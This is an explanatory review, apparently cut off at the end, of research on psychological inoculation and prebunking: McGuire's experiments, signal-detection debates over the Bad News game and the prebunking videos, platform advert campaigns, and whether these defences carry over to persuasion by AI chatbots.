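# Whether prebunking and inoculation protect people against personalized persuasion by AI chatbots

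## What inoculation is and why an AI conversation tests it differently

Psychological inoculation prepares people to resist persuasion by warning them about it and showing them a weakened example along with its refutation. Prebunking is the applied name for inoculation and similar measures that reach people before misleading content does. Psychologists developed the method in the early 1960s using written arguments, and researchers have since applied it to online misinformation through games, short videos and social media campaigns. All of these prepare people for fixed messages, such as an article or a headline. An AI chatbot persuades through dialogue and can tailor each reply to what the person has just typed, and in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) such systems were more persuasive than human experts. Whether inoculation still helps against them is a fairly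 new question.

Warnings, the simplest measure, seem to offer partial protection so far. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found that a few sentences about how chatbots can be prompted to persuade removed about half of the attitude change, the shift in a person's stated position from before the conversation to after it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, got a similar result by disclosing the chatbot's actual instructions. This protection may not hold everywhere. In a shopping experiment, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a "Sponsored" label and a briefing about promoted products made no significant difference to what people chose. There is less evidence on inoculation proper, which also teaches people how to answer the persuader,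 and there are reasons to doubt that its successes with headlines carry over to AI conversations.

### McGuire's theory

William McGuire, a social psychologist then at the University of Illinois, started from what he called cultural truisms, beliefs that almost nobody attacks, such as that everyone should brush their teeth after every meal. McGuire reasoned that people avoid counterarguments to these beliefs, so they become confident in them but unpractised at defending them, like someone raised in a germ-free environment who falls ill at the first real exposure. More arguments for toothbrushing would not help them much, but a small dose of the opposing case might, just as a weakened virus stimulates the body's defences.

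*Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023) describes the inoculation treatment as having two steps. One is threat, the realization that a belief you thought was safe is open to attack, which motivates you to defend it. An explicit warning can produce threat, and so can the surprise of meeting a counterargument. The other step is refutational preemption, in which people read a weakened counterargument along with a rebuttal they can use to defend the belief.

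*The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (McGuire, 1961) tested this on 168 students and four health truisms. The students read texts of about 600 words and then rated their beliefs on a 15-point scale. The average was 12.44 with no attack and no defence, and 9.94 after a strong attack alone. Students who had first read a refutation of the attack's arguments averaged 12.16 after the attack, while those who had read only reasons in favour of the belief averaged 10.54. Before any attack, however, this supportive text had strengthened the belief the most, to 13.48. A defence can therefore strengthen a belief at first and still protect it poorly against a later attack.

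In the same experiment, when the attack used arguments that the refutation had not covered, belief fell to 9.96, practically the level of students with no defence. Two earlier studies had found considerable protection against new arguments, and McGuire attributed the difference to time. Those studies had left two days or a week between defence and attack, long enough for people to look for support for a belief they now knew to be vulnerable, but here the attack followed at once. Students who read a supportive text along with the refutation already had such support, and their belief stayed at a little over 11 against new arguments, which gives his explanation some indirect support.

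Later research mostly found wider protection. Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, summarizes one finding of Banas and Rains's 2010 meta-analysis as "umbrella protection", meaning that resistance extended to counterarguments the treatment had not addressed. *Examining the Blanket of Protection Conferred by Inoculation* (2016) also tested topics that the treatment had not touched. Inoculated people were more resistant to persuasion on two out of three, apparently because they had got into the habit of arguing back.

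Fransen and colleagues point out gaps in the meta-analysis. The overall effect was positive, but some individual studies found no effect or a backfire, only about half compared inoculation with a supportive text, and none of McGuire's own experiments could be included because the 1960s reports lacked the necessary statistics. They therefore reran the first inoculation experiment with 679 students at Dutch universities, and attacked the beliefs two to seven days after the treatment. Inoculated students again changed their minds less than students who received a supportive text or no treatment. So the basic effect is real, at least for truisms attacked in essays.

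### Kinds of inoculation, and what a bare warning leaves out

McGuire's version is issue-based, meaning that it prepares people for specific claims about one subject. Technique-based inoculation teaches them to recognize manipulation methods that recur across claims. For climate change, an issue-based treatment might explain why the signatures on one petition by supposed scientists prove little, while a technique-based treatment would explain the trick of passing people off as experts, whatever the topic. Much of the recent work on misinformation is technique-based because nobody can rebut every false story in advance.

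Treatments also differ in how much people have to do. In passive inoculation, people read or watch a ready-made refutation, while in active inoculation they produce something themselves, such as an essay in the 1960s or manipulative posts in the online game *Bad News*. The evidence doesn't clearly show that active inoculation works better, though the idea sounds plausible. Komissarov takes the game as evidence for it, but Fransen and colleagues note that the reading and writing versions in the first experiment gave the same results, and Hammel (2025), in *Meta-Analysis Of Solutions To Wide-Spread Misinformation*, concluded that neither form is clearly superior.

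A forewarning does less than any of these, because it tells people that a persuasion attempt is coming but doesn't teach them how to answer it. Forewarning and inoculation are easy to confuse because an inoculation usually contains a warning and people loosely call both prebunking, but their research literatures are separate. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed*, ran two meta-analyses of warnings and excluded inoculation studies because those also supply arguments about the issue.

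Wood and Quinn found that after a warning but before the message itself, people had on average already moved toward the position they expected to hear, by 0.37 standard deviations. They think that people were protecting their self-image, because someone who expects to lose an argument can avoid feeling gullible by conceding early. On subjects with direct consequences for them, people instead held more firmly to their own views. Once the message arrived, warnings produced resistance. An earlier meta-analysis of 12 studies, by Benoit in 1998, also found this resistance, with a modest average correlation of 0.18 between being warned and being less persuaded. A chatbot trial should therefore measure attitudes before the warning, as Orchinik and Rand's experiments did, because a later first measurement would miss some of the movement.

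Several of the main trials of defenses against persuasive chatbots used only warnings or disclosures. Their results show whether those measures work, but provide little evidence for or against McGuire's inoculation theory. Fransen and colleagues make this point about forewarnings, disclosures, warning labels and prebunking in general. These measures derive from inoculation theory, but the studies lack elements that a strict test of it would need.

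### Persuasion knowledge

Consumer research offers a rival account of why a warning might work. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) proposed that people learn who tries to influence them, with what aims and by what tactics, and that they use this knowledge to cope with each new attempt. *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) describes it as a kind of literacy in marketing tactics and in what marketers hope to gain by them. On this view, a warning doesn't need to include a refutation. It only has to make people see that the helpful assistant is closer to a salesman, and they can then respond using what they already know about persuasion.

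If inoculation theory is right about what protects people, it should matter a lot which arguments the preparation refuted and how much practice people got. If recognizing persuasive intent is what protects them, as the persuasion-knowledge account holds, a warning should help when it tells people something they did not know, and a longer course might add little. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's trial fits the persuasion-knowledge account rather well. Their disclosure contained no rebuttals, yet people who saw it were afterwards more aware that someone had tried to persuade them, by 0.71 points on a 7-point scale, and reported more arguing back, by 0.49. But the trial measured both after the attitude question, so the order of cause and effect is unknown. McGuire would also have expected inoculated people to argue back more, so that result fits both accounts.

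McGuire's procedure is a reason to keep treating inoculation as separate from learning to spot a persuader. The students believed they were taking a test of analytic thinking and underlined the key clause in each paragraph, a task chosen partly to disguise the persuasive aim. Very little of their resistance can have come from noticing that someone was trying to persuade them. There are probably two routes to resistance, and a good treatment could use both.

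### Why conversation may be a harder test

Most modern evidence on prebunking comes from rating tasks. Participants judge a fixed list of headlines or posts that mixes true items with false ones, or manipulative items with fair ones. Researchers calculate discrimination, the ability to tell the two kinds apart, and response bias, a general tendency to call items true or false regardless of what they are. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a study of on-screen alerts during AI chats, points out that results from static media don't establish whether prebunking transfers to conversations that alternate between manipulative and helpful turns.

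A chatbot's next message depends on the reader's last one, whereas the headline in a rating task stays the same. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, contrast chatbots even with interactive prebunking games, where a fixed decision tree limits the possible responses. Suppose a resident has learned to answer the case for denser housing by saying that new blocks contain mostly expensive flats. That reply works every time against a leaflet, but a chatbot can respond that expensive new flats free up cheaper old ones, which the lesson never covered. McGuire's refutations gave no immediate protection against arguments they had not covered. Umbrella protection may still help the resident, but the experiments behind it mostly used messages that could not reply.

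Dialogue also gives people room to resist. Wardle and colleagues draw on transcripts in which a chatbot tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. The people most invested in a theory pushed back hard, though nobody had trained them to, and some told the chatbot it was naive about official sources. Voicing an objection may strengthen it, or it may give the chatbot what it needs for its next reply.

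A chatbot can also persuade without the false claims used in headline tasks or the tactics that technique-based lessons teach people to notice, such as scapegoating and fake experts. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot was instructed to use facts and evidence and to conceal its goal. If every claim in a conversation is accurate but the chatbot leaves out the evidence against its position, a person looking for lies or tricks will find none. Orchinik and Rand's warning mentions selective presentation, but people can know that evidence may be missing without knowing what it is.

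Conversation trials also measure a different outcome. Unlike whether a headline is false, a question such as whether a town should allow denser housing mostly has no correct answer, so these trials measure how far people's views moved and count less movement as protection. But a person who weighs the chatbot's case and finds it one-sided may get the same score as a person who stops listening, and if the case was a good one, the person who stopped listening is worse off. Getting better at spotting manipulation may not make people better at judging what is true, either. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies in which inoculation against emotional manipulation helped people identify it but did not help them tell true from false without an added reminder to think about accuracy.

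McGuire anticipated part of the problem in the 1961 paper, calling it "risky to generalize" from forced reading of an authoritative text to other kinds of attack, such as one by friends or by an authority who is physically present. McGuire also expected controversial beliefs to behave differently from truisms, since people already know that others dispute them and may prefer supportive arguments to a reminder of the other side's best points. Political conversations with a chatbot differ from McGuire's toothbrushing example in both the kind of attack and the kind of belief. These differences are only reasons for doubt. Komissarov, who wants to build AI literacy courses on inoculation, calls the application theoretically grounded but empirically untested.

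### Measuring the protection

Trials commonly report a percent reduction, the share of the control group's attitude change that a defence removes:

percent reduction = 100 × (1 − change with the defence ÷ change in the control group)

In a hypothetical trial scored on a 0–100 scale, people who talk to the chatbot without a warning move 10 points toward its position, and people with a warning move 6, a reduction of 40%. If a weaker chatbot moved unwarned people by 1 point and warned people by 0.6, the reduction would also be 40%, but the warning would have prevented only 0.4 points of change instead of 4. Readers therefore need the difference in points as well as the percentage. The percentage also becomes unstable when the control group hardly moves, because a small error in the denominator can double or halve it.

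In McGuire's data, the attack alone lowered belief by 2.50 points. When the attack used arguments that had been refuted beforehand, belief fell by 0.28 points, a loss 89% smaller. When it used new arguments, belief fell by 2.48 points, a loss only about 1% smaller.

Orchinik and Rand report the effect of their warnings as both a 48.1% reduction and a difference of 2.06 points. The control groups moved by a pooled 8.42 points, and 2.06 is only about a quarter of that, presumably because each average weights the individual topics and experiments differently. It is fair to describe the effect as about half in proportional terms and two points in absolute terms.

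The denominator of the percentage reduction, which is the opinion change among unwarned people, can also overstate persuasion. For anyone with a clear opinion, Orchinik and Rand's chatbot always argued the opposite side, and they caution that the before-to-after change is therefore not a clean estimate of persuasion. People who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time anyway, which here looks just like being persuaded. If this accounted for 2 points of the change in each group of the invented trial, then the chatbot persuaded unwarned people by 8 points instead of 10 and warned people by 4 instead of 6. The true reduction would be 50% instead of 40%, although the difference between the groups would still be 4 points.

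## Whether prebunking games and videos improve judgement or only raise suspicion

The best-known modern inoculations, an online game called *Bad News* and a set of 90-second videos, teach people about manipulation techniques. Many studies have found that after playing or watching, people rate misleading posts as less reliable or more manipulative. This could mean that people have become better at telling good content from bad, or that they now trust everything a little less. Researchers have argued over which explanation is right since 2023, partly by reanalysing one another's data.

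### The *Bad News* game

In *Bad News* the player spreads misinformation and tries to gain followers without losing credibility. The game shows Twitter-style posts, and the player chooses what to do next. It rewards choices that use manipulation techniques and steers reluctant players back toward them. Players earn a badge for each of six techniques: discrediting opponents, using emotional language, polarizing groups, impersonating people through fake accounts, spreading conspiracy theories and trolling. The game takes about 15 minutes. More than a million people have played it, according to Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, and it is available in over 20 languages.

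In the first evaluation of *Bad News*, about 14,000 online players rated the same headlines before and after the game and rated the fake ones as less reliable afterwards, but there was no control group. In *Good News about Bad News*, Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2020) added a control group, assigning 196 people to play either *Bad News* or an unrelated game. They measured how well people spotted misinformation techniques in 18 fake headlines. *Bad News* players improved more than the control group and also became more confident.

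But all 18 headlines were fake, so someone who left the game believing that all news is manipulative would have done very well on them. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) points out that the participants also rated three true tweets, which the published report left out. Those tweets later became part of the dispute.

### Six trials of the short videos

Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues ran larger and better controlled trials in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022). They made five animated videos with Jigsaw, a Google unit where one of the researchers worked. The videos cover emotionally manipulative language, incoherence (arguments that contradict each other), false dichotomies (pretending there are only two options), scapegoating and ad hominem attacks (attacking the person instead of the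 argument). Each video warns viewers that people may try to mislead them, explains why the technique is misleading and shows harmless, funny examples of it. The incoherence video, for instance, uses a scene from the cartoon *Family Guy*.

Each trial randomly assigned between 1,068 and 1,095 American adults to watch either an inoculation video or a video about freezer burn. Roozenbeek and colleagues give a total of 6,464 participants, but the six samples they list add up to 6,484. Everyone then saw ten invented social media posts on subjects the videos had not covered. Each post had a manipulative version and a neutral one of similar content and length, and each participant saw one version at random. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated whether the post used the technique, how confident they were in that judgement, whether the post was trustworthy and whether they would share it.

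The main outcome was discernment, the difference between a person's average ratings of neutral and manipulative posts. The table shows how far the inoculated group was ahead of the control group in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

| Video | Recognizing the technique | Judging trustworthiness | Choosing what to share |
|---|---|---|---|
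| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Emotional language, repeated a year later | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Incoherence | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| False dichotomies | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Ad hominem attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

These are good results for 90-second animated videos. The videos also raised viewers' confidence in four of the five trials that measured it, and the benefit did not consistently depend on people's politics, education or style of thinking. Roozenbeek and colleagues suggest that the scapegoating and incoherence videos did less well because the control group was already better at spotting those two techniques.

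The gains in recognition are much larger than those in trust and sharing, though. Some of the gain in recognition may be vocabulary, because the question asked whether a post "contains a false dichotomy" and only one group had just heard the term explained. The trust ratings are a better guide to whether people would treat a post differently, and there the effects are mostly small. People also gave all these ratings within minutes of the video. (Roozenbeek and colleagues tested two of the videos as YouTube advertisements too, where the effect was much smaller.)

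The trials show that people got better at telling manipulative posts from neutral ones, which is a different skill from telling true claims from false ones. A manipulative post did not have to be false. For example, a post that makes us choose between better schools and less crime is a false dichotomy, but it contains no factual claim that a reader could check.

A newer set of videos did somewhat worse. Biddlestone and colleagues (2025) tested three videos, one each on polarization, conspiracy theories and fake experts, with 1,583 people. All three made people better at detecting manipulative posts, and none changed how people saw non-manipulative posts. Only the polarization video significantly improved discernment between the two.

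### Separating judgement from suspicion

Signal detection theory, which grew out of research on radar operators in the Second World War, offers a way to separate the two explanations. An operator who reports every blip as a plane will never miss a plane, but will also raise many false alarms. With news, researchers count two things: the share of true items that a person calls true (H, for hits) and the share of false items that the person calls true (F, for false alarms). Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, give the two standard measures:

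d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% gives 0 and a share of 84% gives about 1. Discrimination, d′, is 0 when a person calls the same share of true and false items true, and it grows as the difference between those two shares increases. Response bias, c, is 0 when a person is as likely to reject a true item as to accept a false one, and positive when the person tends to call items false.

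Suppose people judge 70% of true headlines and 30% of false headlines to be true before playing a game, and 60% and 20% afterwards.

Before: d′ = 0.5244 − (−0.5244) = 1.05, and c = −½ (0.5244 − 0.5244) = 0

After: d′ = 0.2533 − (−0.8416) = 1.09, and c = −½ (0.2533 − 0.8416) = 0.29

Belief in false headlines has fallen by 10 points, but so has belief in true headlines. Nearly all of the change is suspicion, and people are hardly any better at telling true headlines from false ones. A study that measured only belief in false headlines would make this result look like a success.

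In everyday use, this could do more harm than good, because most news people see is true. If 90 of 100 headlines were true, the people in this example would reject 27 true ones and believe 3 false ones before the game. After it, they would reject 36 true ones and believe 2 false ones, so they would avoid one false belief but reject nine more true headlines. People also seem to lean toward suspicion already. Pfänder and Altay compared errors in 303 results from 67 papers, and in 203 of them people made more mistakes on true news than on false news. Whether the game helps overall still depends on the stakes, since believing one investment scam can do more harm than doubting nine accurate headlines.

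Subtracting one average rating from another, as the video trials did, is better than looking at false items alone, but a change in bias can still affect the result. If the people in the example had become more suspicious with no change in d′, they might have called 51% of true headlines and 15% of false ones true. The gap would have shrunk from 40 points to 36, which looks like worse judgement although only the bias changed. With other starting points, a change in bias alone can look like better judgement.

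When people rate items on a scale, researchers can use every rating level instead of a single cutoff. They first count only the highest rating as "true", then the two highest, and so on, and plot H against F at each step. This gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half. An area of 0.5 means people do no better than guessing, and 1 means they discriminate perfectly.

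Chatbot trials that treat a smaller change in attitude as evidence of protection have a similar weakness. To tell judgement from suspicion, they would also need to test people who had the same training and then talked to a fair and accurate chatbot.

### The case that games only raise suspicion

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, applied ROC analysis to five earlier studies of *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, a similar game about COVID-19 misinformation. Where the true and fake items were comparable, neither game improved discrimination, and players gave more "false" answers to both true and fake news. With the three true tweets restored to Basol and colleagues' data, the *Bad News* group's discrimination rose by a non-significant 0.09 standard deviations, while their bias toward "false" rose by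 0.47. The control group barely changed on either measure.

The first evaluation did show some improvement in discrimination (0.17), but its true and fake headlines were not comparable. The researchers had invented the fake headlines, while the true ones were well-known news stories that players rated as almost completely reliable before the game. Belief in the true headlines therefore had little room to rise. Because the stories were so well known, they may also have been less affected by a general fall in trust that would have lowered belief in ordinary news.

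A controlled experiment by Graham and colleagues with 353 Canadian undergraduates agreed with the reanalysis. Playing *Bad News* made people more suspicious but had little if any effect on their ability to tell true from false. Graham and colleagues caution that the ratings can't show whether players found the tweets less believable or only used the rating scale differently.

Other positive results have also looked weaker on closer inspection. Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden (2022), in *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation*, reported that the game protected players against misinformation that had gone viral. In signal detection terms, the 1,216 players in their first experiment improved by 0.02 in discrimination and moved by 0.37 toward suspicion, so almost all of the change was increased suspicion.

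The strongest result in the game's favour came from India, where Iyengar and colleagues found a gain in discrimination of 0.45 among 1,002 adults. All of them saw one set of headlines before the game and another after it, so the gain may have arisen because the second set was easier. Seabrooke and colleagues tested this by showing the same headlines to 150 Indian participants, half of whom saw the sets in reverse order. Discrimination, measured as the area under the curve, was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it. A Bayesian analysis favoured no change over a change by about ten to one. On average, the game did not make these players significantly more suspicious either.

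This null result comes from a test with only two true headlines and six fake ones, so a single odd headline could change the score considerably. The sample was large enough to detect an effect of about 0.3 but would probably have missed one of 0.1. Seabrooke and colleagues accept that a larger sample might have shown an improvement, but they doubt that such a small improvement would be worthwhile.

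### The pooled analyses

Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) answered the criticism with far more data in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*. They reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants, using signal detection theory as the critics had asked. Both games and videos helped participants tell reliable from unreliable news, and neither increased response bias. The researchers conclude that large campaigns can use inoculation without making people distrust credible news.

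Sun, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They combined individual data from 30 experiments with 30,530 people in a network meta-analysis, which compares several treatments at once through the groups that the experiments share. Inoculation barely changed d′ (by 0.002, 95% credible interval −0.127 to 0.144) but moved c toward "false" by 0.104 (95% credible interval 0.008 to 0.212).

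This is weaker evidence about inoculation than the total of 30,530 participants suggests. Most of them were in control groups or received something else, such as a media literacy lesson or money for correct answers. Sun and colleagues had only 729 inoculated people in their main analysis and 2,711 in an extended one. They also converted all ratings to "true" or "false", treated answers at the midpoint of a scale as missing and excluded people with missing values. The 1-to-7 scales in the *Bad News* and video trials have such a midpoint, so this rule may have affected inoculation studies more than others. The estimate for d′ is also consistent with a small real gain.

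Older meta-analyses are less informative because they did not separate discrimination from bias in this way. Lu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, found a gain in discernment of 0.20 across 12 comparisons, but they used difference scores. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation* covers 40 studies and 85,373 people, but its only outcomes are the credibility of misleading content and people's willingness to share it, so it cannot show whether belief in true content changed.

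| Analysis | Inoculation data | Discrimination | Response bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modirrousta-Galian and Higham | Five studies of two games | No gain with comparable items | More "false" answers |
| Lu and colleagues | 12 comparisons of games and other formats | Gain of 0.20, by difference scores | Not measured separately |
| Simchon and colleagues | 33 experiments with games and videos | Gain | No increase |
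| Sun and colleagues | 729 inoculated people in the main analysis | No gain (0.002) | More "false" answers (0.104) |

### Why the analyses disagree

Part of the disagreement is probably about the size of the effect. Seabrooke and colleagues list signal detection results from 14 earlier *Bad News* experiments, including 15 effect sizes for discrimination among people who played the game. Fourteen of these are positive, but 13 of the 14 are 0.20 or less and most are not statistically significant. Critics who consider each study separately will therefore see mostly non-significant results, although pooling the studies would probably show a small but reliable gain. Some of that gain may not come from the game, because most of these experiments had no control group and people can do better on a second test for other reasons.

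The type of item probably matters more. The critics ask whether people can tell true headlines from false ones. In the video trials, the right answer depends on whether a post uses a manipulation technique, which a lesson on techniques helps people spot. Simchon and colleagues pooled games and videos under the broader heading of reliable and unreliable news, so their positive result need not mean that people became much better at judging truth. Techniques are also only a rough guide to truth. Seabrooke and colleagues cite research showing that reputable newspapers covered COVID-19 in a highly polarized way, and polarization is one of the six techniques that *Bad News* teaches people to suspect.

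Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues (2024), in *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*, tested both skills in five studies with 7,286 people. They took headlines based on real true and false stories and varied whether the wording was emotionally manipulative, so a true headline could be manipulative and a false one calm. People who had watched the video on emotional language were better at recognizing emotional manipulation, as in the earlier trials, but no better at telling true from false. The team included researchers who had helped make and test the video, so hostility toward inoculation is an unlikely explanation for the result.

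It also matters who ran the experiments. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham declared no conflicts of interest, although they are also two of the three people behind the later null result from India. Simchon's team includes Sander van der Linden and Stephan Lewandowsky, who helped to develop the interventions. The team preregistered its analysis and shared its data and code, which makes selective reporting less of a worry. But Stafford, in the newsletter *Helping people spot misinformation*, notes that the 33 experiments all came from the same extended research group. If the group tends to write fake items with unusually clear signs of being fake, all its experiments will exaggerate how much people learn, and pooling them will not remove the error. Stafford has no evidence that the items have this flaw, and thought inoculation more likely to work after reading the meta-analysis than before.

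The disagreement about suspicion is harder to explain. In several of the early game experiments, the shift toward answering "false" was large, and larger than in the control group, so repeated testing can't explain all of it. Later experiments on Seabrooke and colleagues' list show smaller shifts, and in one the players became slightly more trusting. Averaging many differently designed studies could hide an increase that occurs with only some versions of a game. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* shows that suspicion doesn't always increase. One of the inoculations it tested made people slightly better at spotting false claims against climate action (0.11), while their answers to true claims, and to false claims in favour of action, stayed practically the same.

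On the evidence so far, the videos teach people to recognize the tricks they cover. It's much less certain that the videos or games help people judge whether a claim is true, and any such benefit is probably small. The criticism that inoculation makes people distrustful in general fits the early studies of the games better than the videos.

### What improves judgements of truth

Pennycook and colleagues also found that the emotion video did help people tell true headlines from false ones when it was paired with an accuracy prompt, a short reminder to think about accuracy. The improvement came from greater belief in true headlines, whereas general suspicion would have lowered that belief. On its own, the video may have taught people what manipulation looks like without giving them a reason to ask whether the claim was true.

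Feedback seems to help a little too. In one experiment on Seabrooke and colleagues' list, with 2,558 people, some played *Bad News* and then did exercises with feedback on whether their judgements were right, while others only played. Discrimination rose by 0.06 with feedback and did not improve without it. Both groups became more suspicious, by 0.16 with feedback and 0.35 without. Seabrooke and colleagues reasonably call the gain in discrimination negligible, but the smaller rise in suspicion may be worth having. They think *Bad News* gives people too little practice at recognizing true news, and feedback on true items is one way to supply it.

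Motivation may matter more than prebunking games or videos. In Sun and colleagues' analysis, financial incentives were the only measure that clearly improved discrimination, by 0.199 (interval 0.089 to 0.314), and they did not change response bias. Paying the public to read carefully is not feasible. But if money helps people who have had no lesson, some of their mistakes must come from lack of effort, and a lesson in manipulation techniques would do little to prevent those.

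Inoculation might also work by changing what people choose to read. In an experiment on news choice, it steered people away from unreliable sources but did not neutralize the effect of their content. That could still be useful on a news site, where readers can easily choose another source. It would help less with a chatbot that people already use and trust for other things.

Methods other than inoculation also improve judgement. *Combating misinformation*, a megastudy (a very large experiment that compares many treatments under the same conditions), tested nine interventions on 33,233 Americans, using the same set of true, false and misleading headlines about health and politics. A wide variety of them improved discernment, both when people judged accuracy and when they decided what to share. The methods work through different psychological mechanisms, so a gain after inoculation is weak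 evidence for McGuire's theory in particular. A short list of tips or a reminder about accuracy might work about as well as a 15-minute game, and would be easier to give to a chatbot user.

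## Platform campaigns and AI-made prebunks

Google and its partners have reached tens of millions of people with prebunking campaigns, and AI has made prebunks cheap to write and film. In these respects the method scales, as people who run campaigns often say. But the effect per person reached is much weaker when the videos run as ads than in laboratory trials, and the main field trials have not shown that a campaign changed what people believe or share.

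### Adverts on YouTube

Roozenbeek and colleagues ran two of their videos, on emotional language and false dichotomies, as skippable YouTube adverts aimed at American adults who had recently watched political or news content. Over 15 days YouTube showed the adverts to about 5.4 million people, of whom 967,347 watched for at least 30 seconds. Within a day YouTube offered a random 30% of these viewers a one-question quiz, and 11,432 people answered, typically about 18 hours after the advert. A control group of 11,200 users who had not seen the adverts answered the same questions.

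Each person saw one headline, such as a claim that caffeine either keeps you awake for four hours or does nothing, and chose from four answers, for example a command, emotional language, a false dichotomy or none of these. Viewers did better than the control group by 0.09 on Cohen's *h*, a measure of the difference between two percentages. An *h* of 0.09 is at most about 4.5 percentage points, and Roozenbeek and colleagues give the gain as about 5%. The result was just below 0.10, which they had set before the trial as the smallest effect that would interest them. The effect was 0.13 for the false dichotomies video and 0.05 for the emotional language video.

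*Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026) later summarized the gain as 5% to 10%. Only the best of the six headlines came near a gain of 10 percentage points.

The videos' effect on YouTube was a fifth or less of their effect in the laboratory. Part of the drop comes from the measurement, because the laboratory's average of ten ratings is much less noisy than the single multiple-choice answer used on YouTube. The rest presumably comes from the delay and from people's lack of interest in an advert shown before their video.

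A one-question quiz can show that some people remember enough of an advert the next day to identify a manipulation technique. It can't show whether they can tell manipulative headlines from others, because all six headlines were manipulative. General suspicion wouldn't be enough to pick the right technique from four answers, but someone who remembers an advert about false dichotomies may choose "false dichotomy" whatever the headline says. The quiz also didn't measure whether people believed the headline or would share it.

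The viewing group may also have been more patient than the control group. Everyone in it had watched 30 seconds of an advert they could have skipped, while the control group could include people who would have skipped it. If patient people also read headlines more carefully, the true effect is smaller than 4.5 points.

### The largest campaign

Before the European Parliament elections of June 2024, Google, Jigsaw and Moonshot, a company that works against online harms, showed three new videos to Europeans aged 45 and over. The videos covered scapegoating, discrediting opponents and decontextualization (taking information out of context to mislead). Moonshot's *Building Resilience to Misinformation in Europe* reports that the videos reached more than 120 million people on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. This total probably counts some people more than once, since the audiences listed for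 the separate videos add up to about 124 million.

In France, Germany, Italy and Poland, 304,565 people took a one-question quiz on YouTube. People who had seen a prebunking video in the previous 48 hours answered correctly more often than control groups, by an average of 1.53 percentage points. One of the three videos had no effect in Germany, and two had none in Poland. Moonshot multiplied the gains by the size of the audiences and concluded that at least 1.5 million viewers had become better at recognizing manipulation. The multiplication is reasonable, but the result means only that about 1.5 million more people would have answered one question correctly within two days of seeing a video.

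Even people who had to watch the videos did not improve much. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) tested the videos on 19,735 people aged 45 and over and found effects of about 0.08 to 0.38 standard deviations. None of the videos made people rate non-manipulative content as more manipulative, so they did not cause general suspicion. The 50-second versions worked more consistently than the 20-second ones, but YouTube lets advertisers run the shorter ones without a skip button.

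Moonshot compared the two sets of results by dividing the laboratory gains by six, a ratio from earlier research on nudges and on prebunking. This gave 1.61 points, close to the 1.53 points measured on YouTube. One-sixth of the laboratory effect is therefore a sensible first guess for the effect of a new advertising campaign, though few comparisons support it.

### An Instagram feed

Van der Linden and colleagues tested whether prebunking can work on a social media feed, where people can swipe past an advert in a second. Their 19-second video about fearmongering used an invented headline linking yoga to cancer. It ran as an advert in Instagram Stories for six days in February 2025 and reached 375,597 British users aged 18 to 34.

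Of the Instagram users shown the video, only 45,285, or 12%, watched at least half of it, and the researchers invited just these viewers to take the quiz. Instagram does not let advertisers assign users at random, so the researchers used people born in April, July or October as the control group and did not show them the video. One to ten days later, users in both groups saw a manipulative headline and a quiz question with two possible answers. Each group gave 403 responses, and 59.6% of the viewers' answers were right, compared with 38.2% of the control group's. Five months later the figures were 66.4% and 44.0%, though the respondents were probably different people.

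A gain of 21 points after a 19-second advert is surprisingly large, and much of it may not reflect learning. The two answer options were "fearmongering" and "false dilemma", and the video had taught viewers about fearmongering. The control group scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so the wording may have confused people who had not seen the video.

Selection is a more serious problem. Van der Linden and colleagues dropped the 88% of the video group who lost interest and compared the rest with an unfiltered control group. Birth month is a good substitute for random assignment only when everyone offered the video is compared with everyone not offered it. Response rates to the poll also differed, at 0.85% of viewers and 0.34% of the control group. The researchers acknowledge that motivated people were more likely to watch, but they chose this design because including everyone shown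 the advert would have made any effect much harder to detect.

The five-month result is also a reason for caution. Inoculation effects usually fade, but this one stayed the same, as it would if the two groups were different kinds of people from the start. The researchers suggest instead that a single simple technique is easy to remember. Their data can't distinguish between the two explanations, but polling everyone shown the advert could.

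### Why the null result on X tells us little

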